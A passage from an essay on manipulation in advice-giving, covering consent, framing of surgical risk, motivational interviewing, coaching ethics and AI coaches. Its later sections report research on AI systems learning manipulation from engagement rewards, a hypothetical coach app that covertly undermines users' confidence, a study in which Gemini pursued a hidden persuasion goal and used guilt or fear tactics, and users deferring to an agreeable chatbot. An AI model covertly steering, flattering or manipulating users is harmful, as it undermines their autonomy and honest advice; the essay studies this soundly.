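One commenter suggested different rules for changing someone's predictions and changing her preferences. An adviser who honestly describes what he expects to happen doesn't manipulate her, even if she then changes her plans. But he needs her explicit consent to change what she likes, even if the change would be good for her. The commenter would probably agree to be changed to enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

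Under this rule, when Ben notices that Ana's cravings are linked to her job, he can tell her so. Before he starts encouraging her to want another kind of life, he should tell her that the coaching may have this effect and ask whether she wants it to.

Making only honest statements may not be enough, however. Another commenter observed that an adviser can steer someone by choosing which true facts to mention. Ben could accurately describe every pleasant thing about the coast and never mention the winter. The two rules also overlap because, as Byrnes says, beliefs and desires are entangled. Even an honest and complete account of sailing might make Ana love the idea of it, and Ben could hardly get her consent to that without first telling her about sailing.

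Consent also has limits here. Ana can easily imagine liking salad but not losing interest in her career, so consenting to that second change is closer to deciding to find out what it would be like. Her consent would mean more if she could renew or withdraw it as the change went on.

#### Legitimate changes of opinion

Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* asks when people should trust the opinions they will hold later. It starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes the principle as treating one's future self as an expert. Roughly, a person's confidence in a claim today should equal the confidence she expects to have in it later. If Ana is sure that by next week she will think the patches are 70% likely to work, she should think so now.

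The principle has well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Demski adds that he wouldn't trust his opinion a year from now about what he ate yesterday, and that people don't trust what they think while drunk.

Demski calls a change of opinion "legitimate" if it comes about in a way that deserves this trust, and he applies the idea to preferences too. Many people expect that they would enjoy heroin and want more of it if they tried it, but they avoid it because they don't regard that change in their preferences as legitimate. He thinks people would avoid a manipulative AI system for the same reason.

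Ana can use this idea in advance, which answers Byrnes's worry about approval in hindsight. In January she can ask which future versions of herself she would trust. She might trust one who had spent a season sailing, at least about whether she enjoys sailing, but not one who had stopped speaking to everybody who disagreed with Ben.

But she still needs to know what makes a change legitimate. Demski says feedback obtained by manipulating people is not legitimate, so his account would be circular if it explained manipulation by legitimacy alone. He lists dozens of other features that might matter, and we can check some of them without the concept of manipulation, such as whether the reasoning stands up to attempts to disprove it, or whether someone produced it to reach a particular conclusion. Demski suspects legitimacy may be as complex as human values, and doesn't expect a simple theory of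 it. A reader objected that people also have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to very different conclusions. Byrnes found the word helpful, and probably better than "not manipulating", but did not think it was a True Name.

#### Does the outcome depend on who is being advised?

The last reply is to look at the adviser's other clients. If an AI system's goal is a future full of pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments to each person, but everyone it talks to will end up wanting pink ponies, including people who hate horses. According to the commenter who proposed this test, a counsellor's conversations end differently for different people, and we can't predict how without knowing what the person is like.

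If all of Ben's clients stop smoking, that isn't suspicious, because they hired him for that. If they all move to the coast as well, he probably has a view about how people should live. If one moves to the coast, another goes back to college and most stay where they are, then what Ana wanted seems to have depended on her. Unlike most of the other tests, this one doesn't rely on Ana's opinion of her own case. It requires information about many clients, which a company with millions of chatbot users could collect more easily than Ben.

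The commenter admitted that good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same answer. Most people who learn what smoking does to the lungs conclude that it is bad for them, without needing to be manipulated. An adviser could also pass the test by letting each client choose between two outcomes that suit the adviser, then manipulating her toward the one she picked. And if Ben simply flatters people, each client may pursue whatever fantasy she brought with her, so their lives would differ a great deal even though he had manipulated all of them.

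## Doctors and human coaches: when to steer and when to stay neutral

During a session, neither Ana nor Ben has the information needed to compare Ana's earlier and later selves, or the lives of all Ben's clients. Doctors and counsellors also have to decide mid-conversation how hard to push, and their professions have developed rules and habits for deciding this.

### The doctor who would be upset

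Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor would be upset if he refused, and they count this as manipulation. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they describe the patient as intimidated and say the doctor has "a heavy measure of control" through role, authority and the prescription itself.

The objection is that the doctor's displeasure has nothing to do with whether the drug will help the patient. It applies even though he presumably wants to get better, the drug may be the right one, and she makes no secret of how she will react. Her displeasure may not even keep him on the drug for long. If he stops after a week, he may hide this from her, since admitting it would upset her too.

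The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them not to pressure patients to accept their advice. Its guidance, *Decision making and consent* (2020), also requires doctors to explain their reasons for recommending a treatment and to describe the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing.

The rule lets a doctor disagree with her patient and show some feeling. He learns something about the danger if she says she is worried that his blood pressure could cause a stroke, but if she sighs and turns to her screen, he learns only that refusing her advice will be unpleasant.

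Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a gentler case. A stubborn patient won't take heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. Barnhill calls this manipulation, although it is good for him. She doesn't think asking someone out in the same flirtatious way has to be manipulative. One possible reason is that a person's charm is relevant to whether one wants to date them, but not to whether one needs heart medicine.

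The nurse wrongs the patient only slightly, if at all. Greenspan thinks that hints and indirect requests in ordinary conversation don't wrong a person who can easily recognise and resist them. The nurse's patient can probably do both, whereas the doctor's patient recognises the pressure but finds it hard to resist someone whose help he will need again.

### "90% survive" and "10% die"

A doctor can also steer a patient without showing any feeling, by choosing how to describe a risk. The original experiment on this, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

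Some participants read how many patients would live, and others read how many would die. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the wording, which contained these figures for every 100 patients:

| Point in time | Surgery, survival wording | Surgery, mortality wording | Radiation, survival wording | Radiation, mortality wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
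| During or just after treatment | 90 live | 10 die | All live | None die |
| By the end of one year | 68 alive | 32 die | 77 alive | 23 die |
| By the end of five years | 34 alive | 66 die | 22 alive | 78 die |

Of the 247 people who read the survival wording, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that radiation's main advantage seems larger when described as a cut in the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. The wording affected experienced physicians and business students with statistical training at least as much as it affected clinic patients.

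Most people chose surgery under either wording, and nobody in the experiment was facing an operation. Still, a difference of 26 percentage points is large for a change that added no medical facts.

The figures also show why a surgeon can't simply choose the wording that leads to the "right" answer. Surgery leaves more people alive after five years, but radiation leaves more alive after one. A patient who most wants to attend his daughter's wedding in the spring could sensibly choose radiation, while another with young children might accept the immediate risk of surgery for a better chance of seeing them grow up. The GMC warns doctors not to rely on assumptions about how much different outcomes matter to a patient.

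#### Can a choice of words be useful information?

Tversky and Kahneman treat the result as a failure of rationality, because two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, reply that listeners learn something from a speaker's choice of words as well as from the facts. Someone who thinks well of a treatment may be more likely to mention the survivors.

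Let C be the fact that the surgeon favours the operation. If surgeons who favour it are more likely to say "survive" than those who don't, then

P(C | "survive") > P(C | "die").

In other words, a patient who hears "survive" has more reason to think that the surgeon favours the operation than one who hears "die".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons who favour an operation use the survival figure 80% of the time and the others use it 40% of the time. A patient starts out thinking her surgeon is equally likely to favour the operation or not. If she hears "90% survive", the probability that the surgeon favours it rises to two thirds. If she hears "10% die", it falls to a quarter. If she trusts the surgeon's judgement, it is sensible for her to take the surgeon's choice of wording into account.

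Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that wording conveys information of this kind when it describes a single option, such as one treatment's survival rate. They are less sure how much this explains people's choices between a gamble and a certain outcome. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* also rejects the general rule that rational people must respond the same way to logically equivalent statements.

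A patient who leans toward surgery after hearing "90% survive" may have correctly inferred that her surgeon recommends it. But if he makes that recommendation only through his choice of words, she can't easily ask for his reasons, and he can deny having made it. She may also have inferred wrongly, for example if he was reading from a leaflet somebody else wrote. It would be better for him to say, "I would have the operation, and this is why."

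### Why unavoidable framing does not excuse every frame

A doctor has to describe the risk somehow. Even if she gives both figures, she has to give one first. Defenders of nudging sometimes conclude that she may as well choose the description that leads the patient to the better decision.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that, even if framing is manipulative and manipulation always counts against an act, this objection can't help a doctor choose between descriptions when every available one manipulates the patient, because it applies equally to all of them. She should then choose the description that points toward the patient's good, which the paper defines as the medical option that best achieves what the patient wants.

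Noggle uses the story of Jones, who deliberately bumps a rival candidate off a crowded train, to argue that unavoidable contact doesn't excuse a deliberate shove. The paper replies that if Jones has to bump into somebody, he should do it harmlessly or in a way that helps them. On this reading, the story shows only that we shouldn't nudge people into harm.

This answer leaves out whether the decision was Jones's to make. Suppose instead that he thinks his rival looks ill, so he bumps her out at the stop nearest the hospital. He means well and may even be right, but she can still object that he had no business deciding where she got off. Jones couldn't avoid touching people, but he could avoid using that contact to control where she got off. Similarly, a doctor has to use some wording, but she can avoid choosing it to influence this patient's answer. For instance, her hospital could give every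 patient both figures in the same format.

Giving patients both survival and mortality figures does not remove the effect of framing. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both figures, or only the survival figures, chose surgery more often than those who saw only the mortality figures. Giving both is still fairer, because patients can compare them and ask why the same risk sounds so different.

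Doctors can easily avoid some wording that influences patients' choices. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, American adults read one of three messages about the same scan of torn knee cartilage. Those whose message described "damage" were more likely to want invasive treatment than those whose message was neutral or described degeneration. Unlike "90% survive" and "10% die", these descriptions don't mean the same thing, so a doctor should ask which is most accurate before asking which has the least effect.

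Doctors can't always claim to be unaware of their influence on patients' decisions. In interviews for *Ethical Management of Elective Surgery Waiting Lists*, a number of clinicians recognised that how they framed the risks and benefits of surgery could significantly affect what patients chose.

#### Is the patient's consent still valid?

A patient's consent can be valid even when the doctor was wrong to use framing. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* gives the example of a furniture salesman who truthfully says that 90% of his couches last more than five years. He doesn't add that 10% fail sooner, but the customer still consents to the purchase. The paper accepts that doctors, unlike salesmen, have a duty to benefit the people they serve, but it argues that a doctor who neglects this duty acts wrongly for a reason unrelated to consent.

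This seems right about many small nudges, but it is less convincing about a patient who would have refused the operation if the surgeon had mentioned deaths instead of survivors. *Physicians' framing and recommendations* argues that framing can violate the requirements of informed consent. Even if the surgeon's patient and the furniture salesman's customer both give valid consent, the patient has an additional complaint, because she went to the surgeon for help in making the decision and customers don't expect that help from a salesman.

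Patients may prefer to hear a hopeful description. In the randomised trial *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, which concerned very premature babies, 196 of 220 participants preferred an optimistic video to a pessimistic one. Their anxiety rose by about the same amount whichever video they saw first. A doctor can respect this preference by asking people how they would like to hear bad news, but wanting a hopeful tone doesn't mean wanting the doctor to use it to get a particular answer.

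### Motivational interviewing

A counsellor whose client wants to change has more reason to take sides. The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing as a way to counsel problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The method starts from the observation that people thinking about change are often ambivalent, and that arguing with them tends to make them defend what they already do. So the counsellor helps them express their own reasons for changing.

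The method has four parts, which can overlap:

- Engaging. The counsellor listens and builds a working relationship.
- Focusing. They agree what the conversation is about and what change, if any, they are working toward.
- Evoking. The counsellor asks questions that draw out the client's reasons for change, and reflects them back to her.
- Planning. When the client seems ready, they work out what she will do.

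#### Example – Why six and not two?

A counsellor asks Ana how important quitting smoking is to her, on a scale from zero to ten. She says six. He asks why she chose six and not two, and she says her children hate the smell and she gets out of breath on the stairs.

If he had asked why she didn't say ten, she would probably have told him how much she enjoys a cigarette after dinner. Both questions are honest, but he chose the one that would lead her to argue for stopping.

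#### When the counsellor should stay neutral

Choosing questions in this way suits Ana, who has asked for help to stop, but it would not suit a woman deciding whether to give her brother a kidney. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral in cases like hers. No answer is right for everyone, and the choice involves her own body and her brother. A counsellor who asked only about her reasons for donating could sway her decision without meaning to.

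To stay neutral, he has to give equal attention to both sides. He might help her list the advantages and disadvantages of donating and of not donating, and ask about each with the same interest. Miller and Rollnick don't recommend this balanced list when the aim is to help someone change, because a smoker who carefully explains what she likes about smoking may talk herself into continuing.

Staying neutral takes more skill than just withholding an opinion. A counsellor who never says what he thinks about kidney donation can still steer the conversation by nodding at only one kind of answer. It would help to check afterwards how often he followed up on answers for and against donating.

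Many clients fall between Ana and the possible donor. A man whose doctor has sent him to talk about his drinking may not have decided to cut down. His health gives the counsellor a reason to favour change, but he hasn't agreed to that goal. The counsellor could begin by asking whether he wants to discuss drinking at all, and accept a "no".

#### Is the method itself manipulative?

Critics of motivational interviewing can say that it gets people to talk themselves into what the counsellor wanted. Greenspan describes a boss who required employees to speak as though they had volunteered for the jobs they took on. A client who hears herself listing reasons to stop drinking might likewise come to believe the idea was hers.

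Miller and Rollnick stress that the reasons must come from the client, and they deny that the method is a way of tricking people into doing what the counsellor wants. Unlike the boss's employees, who had to pretend, Ana really does get out of breath on the stairs. If she had no reasons for stopping, the counsellor's questions couldn't draw any out.

This is a good reply to the charge of deception, but it doesn't show that the method avoids steering the decision. An ambivalent person has true reasons on both sides, and the counsellor gives one side more attention, much as a surgeon might mention only the patients who survived. A weak push can still be unfair to the person it moves, so it isn't much of a defence that the method's effects in trials tend to be modest and vary between problems.

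A better defence is the agreement made in the focusing stage. If Ana has said she wants to stop, she has reason to welcome questions that remind her why. The counsellor can also tell her what he is doing: "I'm going to ask mostly about why you'd like to stop, because that seems to help people. Is that all right?" Telling people that a default is meant to influence them usually does little to weaken its effect, and there is no obvious reason why telling Ana about these questions should stop them from working. The defence applies to the man whose doctor sent him only once he has agreed to a direction.

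### What a coaching agreement has to settle

A coach needs the same kind of agreement, usually in more detail because coaching can last for months. The code of ethics of the International Coaching Federation, a professional body for coaches, requires its coaches to explain what coaching is before the first session, agree with the client on everyone's roles and responsibilities, and make the financial terms clear. They must also be open about conflicts of interest, which would include Ben's commission, and respect the client's right to end the relationship, subject to the terms of the agreement.

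Rules like these require Ben and Ana to discuss how bluntly he may speak at seven in the morning, but don't set the limit themselves. Ana can later point to what they agreed. Her right to leave is also a check on his methods, because Ben knows she can find another coach if the calls become unbearable.

Coaching becomes more complicated when someone other than the client pays. Suppose Ana's employer hires Ben to make her "more resilient". The employer may mean that she should stop complaining about overtime, while Ana hopes to learn how to refuse it. Before they start, all three need to know whose goal Ben is working toward and what he will report to the employer. If he pushes Ana toward the employer's goal while she believes he is working toward hers, he doesn't have her consent, even if the employer has agreed. Greenspan mentions cases in which an outside authority, not the person affected,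 has granted the power to manipulate, and she leaves open how much of this power anyone can legitimately grant.

### Why the same push can be fair from one person and unfair from another

Greenspan explains complaints about manipulation as complaints about "unfair terms of social exchange", and compares them to complaints about price-fixing. We let other people's reactions influence us all the time, and usually there is nothing wrong with that. A manipulator takes advantage of this by making the consequences of saying no artificially worse, and so gains more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice.

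On this account, the complaint is weaker if we gave the person a role that includes influencing us in this way. Greenspan's examples are a teacher who shows students more enthusiasm for a subject than she feels, and a friend who cheers us up by pointing out the good things in our lives. Greenspan doesn't discuss coaches, but Ben's role fits well because Ana hired him to make it harder for her to smoke.

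#### Example – "Don't back out now"

Ana calls Ben on her third day without cigarettes and says she is thinking of smoking again. He tells her, "Don't back out now. I'd be really disappointed."

On the morning of an operation, a patient tells her surgeon that she is having second thoughts. The surgeon says the same thing in the same tone.

Ben is doing his job. Ana set the goal, asked him not to accept excuses, and can ignore his disappointment without losing much. The surgeon's patient is frightened and undressed, and other people are waiting for her to be ready. She may have no other surgeon to go to. She never asked this surgeon to help her overcome her doubts, and he needs to hear them because the operation requires her consent until it begins. If he makes it embarrassing to express them, he can't tell whether she still consents.

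Whether steering is acceptable depends on the subject as well as the relationship. Barnhill describes two cases in which a father spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel guilty. In one, she has booked a holiday in Brazil that he thinks is a waste of money, and he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. In the other, she has embezzled money from her employer, and he tells her to give it back. Barnhill considers only the first manipulative because, by her definition, guilt about theft is appropriate. Greenspan's account suggests another reason. A father may fairly confront an adult daughter about a crime, but he has little right to control how she spends her own savings.

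#### The limits of a role

A role gives someone only limited authority. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew that mutinies while Ulysses is tied to the mast. Ulysses let them tie him up only so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song. Ben exceeds his authority in the same way in version C, when he nags Ana about her job.

Greenspan also objects to people who prevent open discussion of a relationship's terms so that nobody can challenge them. Her example is a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, because he could have assigned something worse. The employees may see what he is doing, but they can't say so. A coach who treats every question about his methods as "resistance" does something similar. His client knows he is pushing her, but he has made it awkward to discuss whether he should.

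A difficulty for this view is that the accepted terms of a relationship may themselves be bad. In a hospital where everybody expects doctors to bully patients, a bullying doctor breaks no local custom. Greenspan can answer that the terms have to be fair as well as accepted, but then we need some way to judge fairness. Patients know less than their doctors, are often ill and may be unable to go elsewhere, so terms that add to the doctor's advantage are hard to defend. Coaching clients are usually in a stronger position, though a lonely client who has come to depend on her coach may not be.

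The same person can move from one role to the other. Suppose a surgeon has told a patient the risks, given her time and accepted that the decision is hers. She chooses the operation, and he explains that she should stop smoking for some weeks beforehand. If she asks him to be strict with her about it, he may be almost as blunt as Ben, though only about the cigarettes. If she starts to doubt whether she wants the operation at all, he should stop pushing and go through the choice with her again. Similarly, if Ana asked Ben whether she should have another child, he should be as neutral as a counsellor talking to someone about donating a kidney, because she has only given him permission to take sides about smoking.

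## AI systems as doctors and coaches

A surgeon who embarrasses a patient into dropping her doubts knows what he is doing, or could realize it on reflection. An AI coach might put similar pressure on a user without anyone intending it. Most accounts of manipulation require intention, so they would not count this pressure as manipulation.

### Steering that nobody planned

#### Example – Ana's app

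Instead of hiring Ben, Ana pays for an app in which an AI coach answers her messages about smoking. The company wants people to keep using the app, so it trains the coach to produce replies that bring them back the next day.

Some of the coach's early replies happen to dwell on how easily people relapse. These replies make users less sure of themselves, and they come back sooner, so training makes such replies more common. After a few months, the coach regularly makes people doubt they could manage without it. Nobody at the company asked for this, and perhaps nobody has noticed.

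*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI systems could come to manipulate people. A language model can learn manipulation by imitation, because the novels and web pages it learns from contain plenty of it. Systems can also learn it from feedback, because developers reward them when people click, keep watching or approve, and manipulation is sometimes the easiest way to get people to do so. For example, a video site's recommender system might draw someone into a long series, which he keeps watching because he has already watched so much that he feels he ought to finish.

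Approval has a similar problem. Developers train chatbots partly on how people rate the chatbots' answers, and a confident tone may win a good rating for a wrong answer. The chatbot then learns to sound sure of itself whether or not it is right.

A system trained on longer-term results has more room to manipulate. No recommender can get a person addicted with one video, but a system that optimises for months of use could do it in small steps. Carroll and colleagues point out the irony that platforms have considered long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait. A company could also end up with such a system by accident, if its staff repeatedly adjust the software and keep whichever version earns the most.

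Some evidence suggests that this has already happened. Social media companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their users' feeds, as we would expect if their systems had learned to favour such posts. But people also write more of whatever gets attention, so the systems may not be the only cause.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation by AI systems. They discuss four features that a definition could use:

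- Incentive. Influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent. We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness. The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm. The influence leaves the person worse off.

Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For Ana's app, one arrow runs from the coach's reply to her confidence, another from her confidence to whether she opens the app tomorrow, and a third from there to the reward. The coach can increase its reward by changing her confidence, so it has an incentive to do so. It may not act on that incentive, for instance because it never produced replies with this effect during training.

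An incentive to influence people isn't a fault in itself. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. If the company rewarded the coach only when users passed a nicotine test after six months, the coach would still have an incentive to influence Ana, but in a direction she had asked for.

Carroll and colleagues use the word "intent" to separate systematic manipulation from accidents, and in their sense it doesn't require a conscious mind. The company could look for intent by changing the conditions so that talk of relapse no longer brings people back. If the coach then found another way to make users doubt themselves, it would seem to have been planning. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, and a system's makers are responsible for its effects whether or not the system has intent.

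Covertness is also difficult to measure. Ana reads every reply but doesn't know that the company's training favoured the discouraging ones, and the company's engineers may not know either. Asking her whether she noticed any manipulation may not help, because people tend to agree with what a researcher suggests.

Like Susser and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues divide open influence into persuasion and coercion, depending on whether the person meaningfully assents. This division fits version A, in which Ana asked to be pushed hard, but not version C, because she can ignore open nagging about her job.

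To judge whether the app harmed Ana, we have to compare her with how she would have been otherwise, but it is unclear whether that means with no app, a better app or Ben. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what influence they want. A social media company, for example, could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its site next month. Ana could tell the company in January that she wants to need the app less by April. The company could then judge the coach by a goal she set before the coach had a chance to change it.

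The app has an incentive to discourage Ana, acts covertly and probably harms her, but it is doubtful whether it has any intent. If manipulation requires intent, the app may not be manipulating her. Without that requirement, the word also covers a system that discourages one user by chance while trying out replies, which seems too broad.

### Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) describes manipulation as a kind of negligence that doesn't require any intent to harm. Manipulators choose a way of influencing people because it works, not because it shows those people real reasons. Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants to communicate something false. Iago plans every step against Othello,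 but on this view he is still careless, because he doesn't care whether Othello has any reason to be jealous.

This describes the app well. Training kept the discouraging replies because they brought users back, regardless of whether Ana had good reason to doubt herself. The managers who chose return visits as the measure may have been kind people who never thought about its effects.

But the account may apply too widely. If the company instead rewarded the coach for negative nicotine tests, training would reinforce whatever got people off cigarettes, including flattery and exaggerated warnings. By Klenk's standard, that coach could be as careless as the first, even though it served the goal Ana chose.

 

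A developer could respond by also checking that the coach's messages are honest and relevant. Ben, too, calls Ana at seven because it works, but he uses the call to remind her of her own reasons for stopping.

Klenk gives a separate account of what it is to be manipulated. On this account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not the cause has a mind. If Iago were a cyborg, Othello would have the same complaint. He would have it even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, because he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. But if a bad dream had made him jealous, nobody would have manipulated him.

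This account lets Ana say that she was manipulated without proving that the app intended anything. She does need to identify an injustice, most obviously that the company sold her help with smoking but carelessly trained the coach in a way that led it to undermine her. Consent matters too, because if she asked for blunt messages, it is hard to see what injustice they do her. Klenk lists the manipulation of a consenting subject in an experiment as a possible counterexample, and answers that an injustice can be small.

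### Trials of AI coaching

The strongest comparison of AI and human coaches comes from diabetes prevention. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes to either an AI-powered app with a digital scale or remote sessions with a human coach, and followed them for a year.

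Participants succeeded if they kept a standard measure of blood sugar below the diabetic level and also met a target for weight loss, for weight loss combined with exercise, or for lower blood sugar. In the AI group 31.7% succeeded, compared with 31.9% in the human group. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the app "noninferior" if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. That margin is generous when only about 32% succeed with a human coach, but they ruled out anything worse than 8.2 points. A larger share of people started the AI programme (93.4%) than the human one (82.7%).

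The trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show how much either kind helped. It also began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* describes an app with personalised recommendations, lessons, self-monitoring and notifications that adapted to the user, which is quite different from a conversation with Ben. A review of such programmes, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found no other randomised trial among its 11 studies, and only two small early studies of chatbots.

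*Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* covers more kinds of coaching. AI coaches had more consistent results for physical activity, while human coaches had more consistent results for well-being and stress, though the differences were small. Only the studies of human coaches measured substance use, so the review can't compare human and AI coaches for someone in Ana's position.

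*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-week randomised study in which 54 people used an exercise app either with or without a conversational coach that uses motivational interviewing. *Bloom* (2025) reports that the coach seemed to affect people's attitudes and motivation more than how much they exercised in the short term. Participants valued conversations that left them in control, for example when the coach helped them find an alternative after a plan fell through. Those findings come from interviews with a small group, so they are better evidence of what people liked than of what works.

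Following an AI's advice doesn't necessarily improve a person's life. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up took place after two weeks, and the rate was 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes advice.

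People seem to pay some attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. That is mildly reassuring on Klenk's account, but a good justification can also be selective.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

A coach could improve its results by manipulating people, so a successful trial doesn't show that the coach's methods were fair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), mainly at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

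Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, on how to divide an investment between two fictional funds, or on which of two fictional food supplements they preferred. Some then discussed the question with the model for at least five turns, while others read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

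In both versions, the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one answer. In one, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it was given no tactics and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

A second AI system searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other. But the additional tactics made little difference to the results:

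| Topic | Compared with reading cards | Compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed opinions more | No significant difference |
| Investments | Both versions changed opinions more | The manipulative version more often strengthened an existing opinion |
| Health | Only the manipulative version reversed more opinions; the other strengthened fewer | The manipulative version reversed more opinions |

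Sabour and colleagues likewise found that giving an adviser a list of tactics added little to the effect of a hidden objective. In the DeepMind study, people were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned others. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a conversation was already going badly.

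The 8.8% figure shows that a model can use manipulative tactics without being told to. The study differs somewhat from Ana's app, though, because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. It also had no honest AI adviser for comparison, so some of the opinion changes may have come from ordinary argument, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge.

The weak results on health are closest to Ana's situation, but they may not apply to her. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects, and the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive. Participants were also choosing a supplement in one short conversation, whereas Ana has been writing to her coach for months about something she badly wants.

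### When users hand over their judgement

Users sometimes ask an AI system to decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI systems classify the conversations and summarise the patterns.

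They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In the severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a delusion, or the user relied on it for moral judgements or for decisions in many parts of life. The most common kind of severe case, the risk of severely distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

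Moderate cases were much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with about 5% on health and wellness and under 1% on software. In the relationship cases, users asked the chatbot what to say and sent its wording unchanged, sometimes over dozens of exchanges. Some regretted it, and one phrase in the summaries is "it wasn't me".

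The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that someone had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But the classifiers made mistakes, and most of the conversations they flagged show only a risk of these outcomes. For example, a person who asked for help with a difficult text message may have got what she wanted.

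In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This is worrying for training on approval, although people choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers couldn't see how they would have rated a different answer.

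#### Does "tell me what to do" count as consent?

These users asked for the chatbot's verdicts and seldom disagreed with them. The chatbot didn't usually force its opinions on them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't always a problem and that adults sometimes choose to give up authority, but they see a potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

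A request gives a chatbot some permission. If a woman asks whether she should leave her husband, the chatbot can discuss her marriage without intruding, which it couldn't do if she had asked for a recipe. But she hasn't agreed to let it work toward a divorce. Unlike Ana, she has no agreed goal yet, so the chatbot should be as neutral as a counsellor would be with someone deciding whether to donate a kidney.

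If she has decided to leave and asks the chatbot for help with the letter, they have an agreed goal, so the chatbot can write the letter. It could still ask her whether it sounds like her.

Even a clear request covers only what the person understands. Someone who asks for advice about a partner may not realise that the chatbot has heard only one side of the story, or that training may have made it agreeable. The person's state of mind also matters. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. A person who is upset can still consent, but their distress is a reason not to treat "I'll do whatever you say" as a considered instruction.

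People also defer to doctors, often sensibly. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor's position creates a similar risk, which medicine addresses through ethical training and a principle of respect for patients' choices. A doctor can still recommend a treatment and explain why, and a chatbot can likewise give its opinion and reasons without giving orders.

If a user spends a month asking the chatbot about every message she sends, its earlier answers may have taught her not to trust her own judgement, so her latest request is weak evidence that she would have chosen this arrangement. As with Ben's secret methods, it would help to agree on a limit or ask her from time to time whether she wants to continue.

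### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent law on manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans selling or using an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- Technique. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
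- Decision. As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- Harm. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

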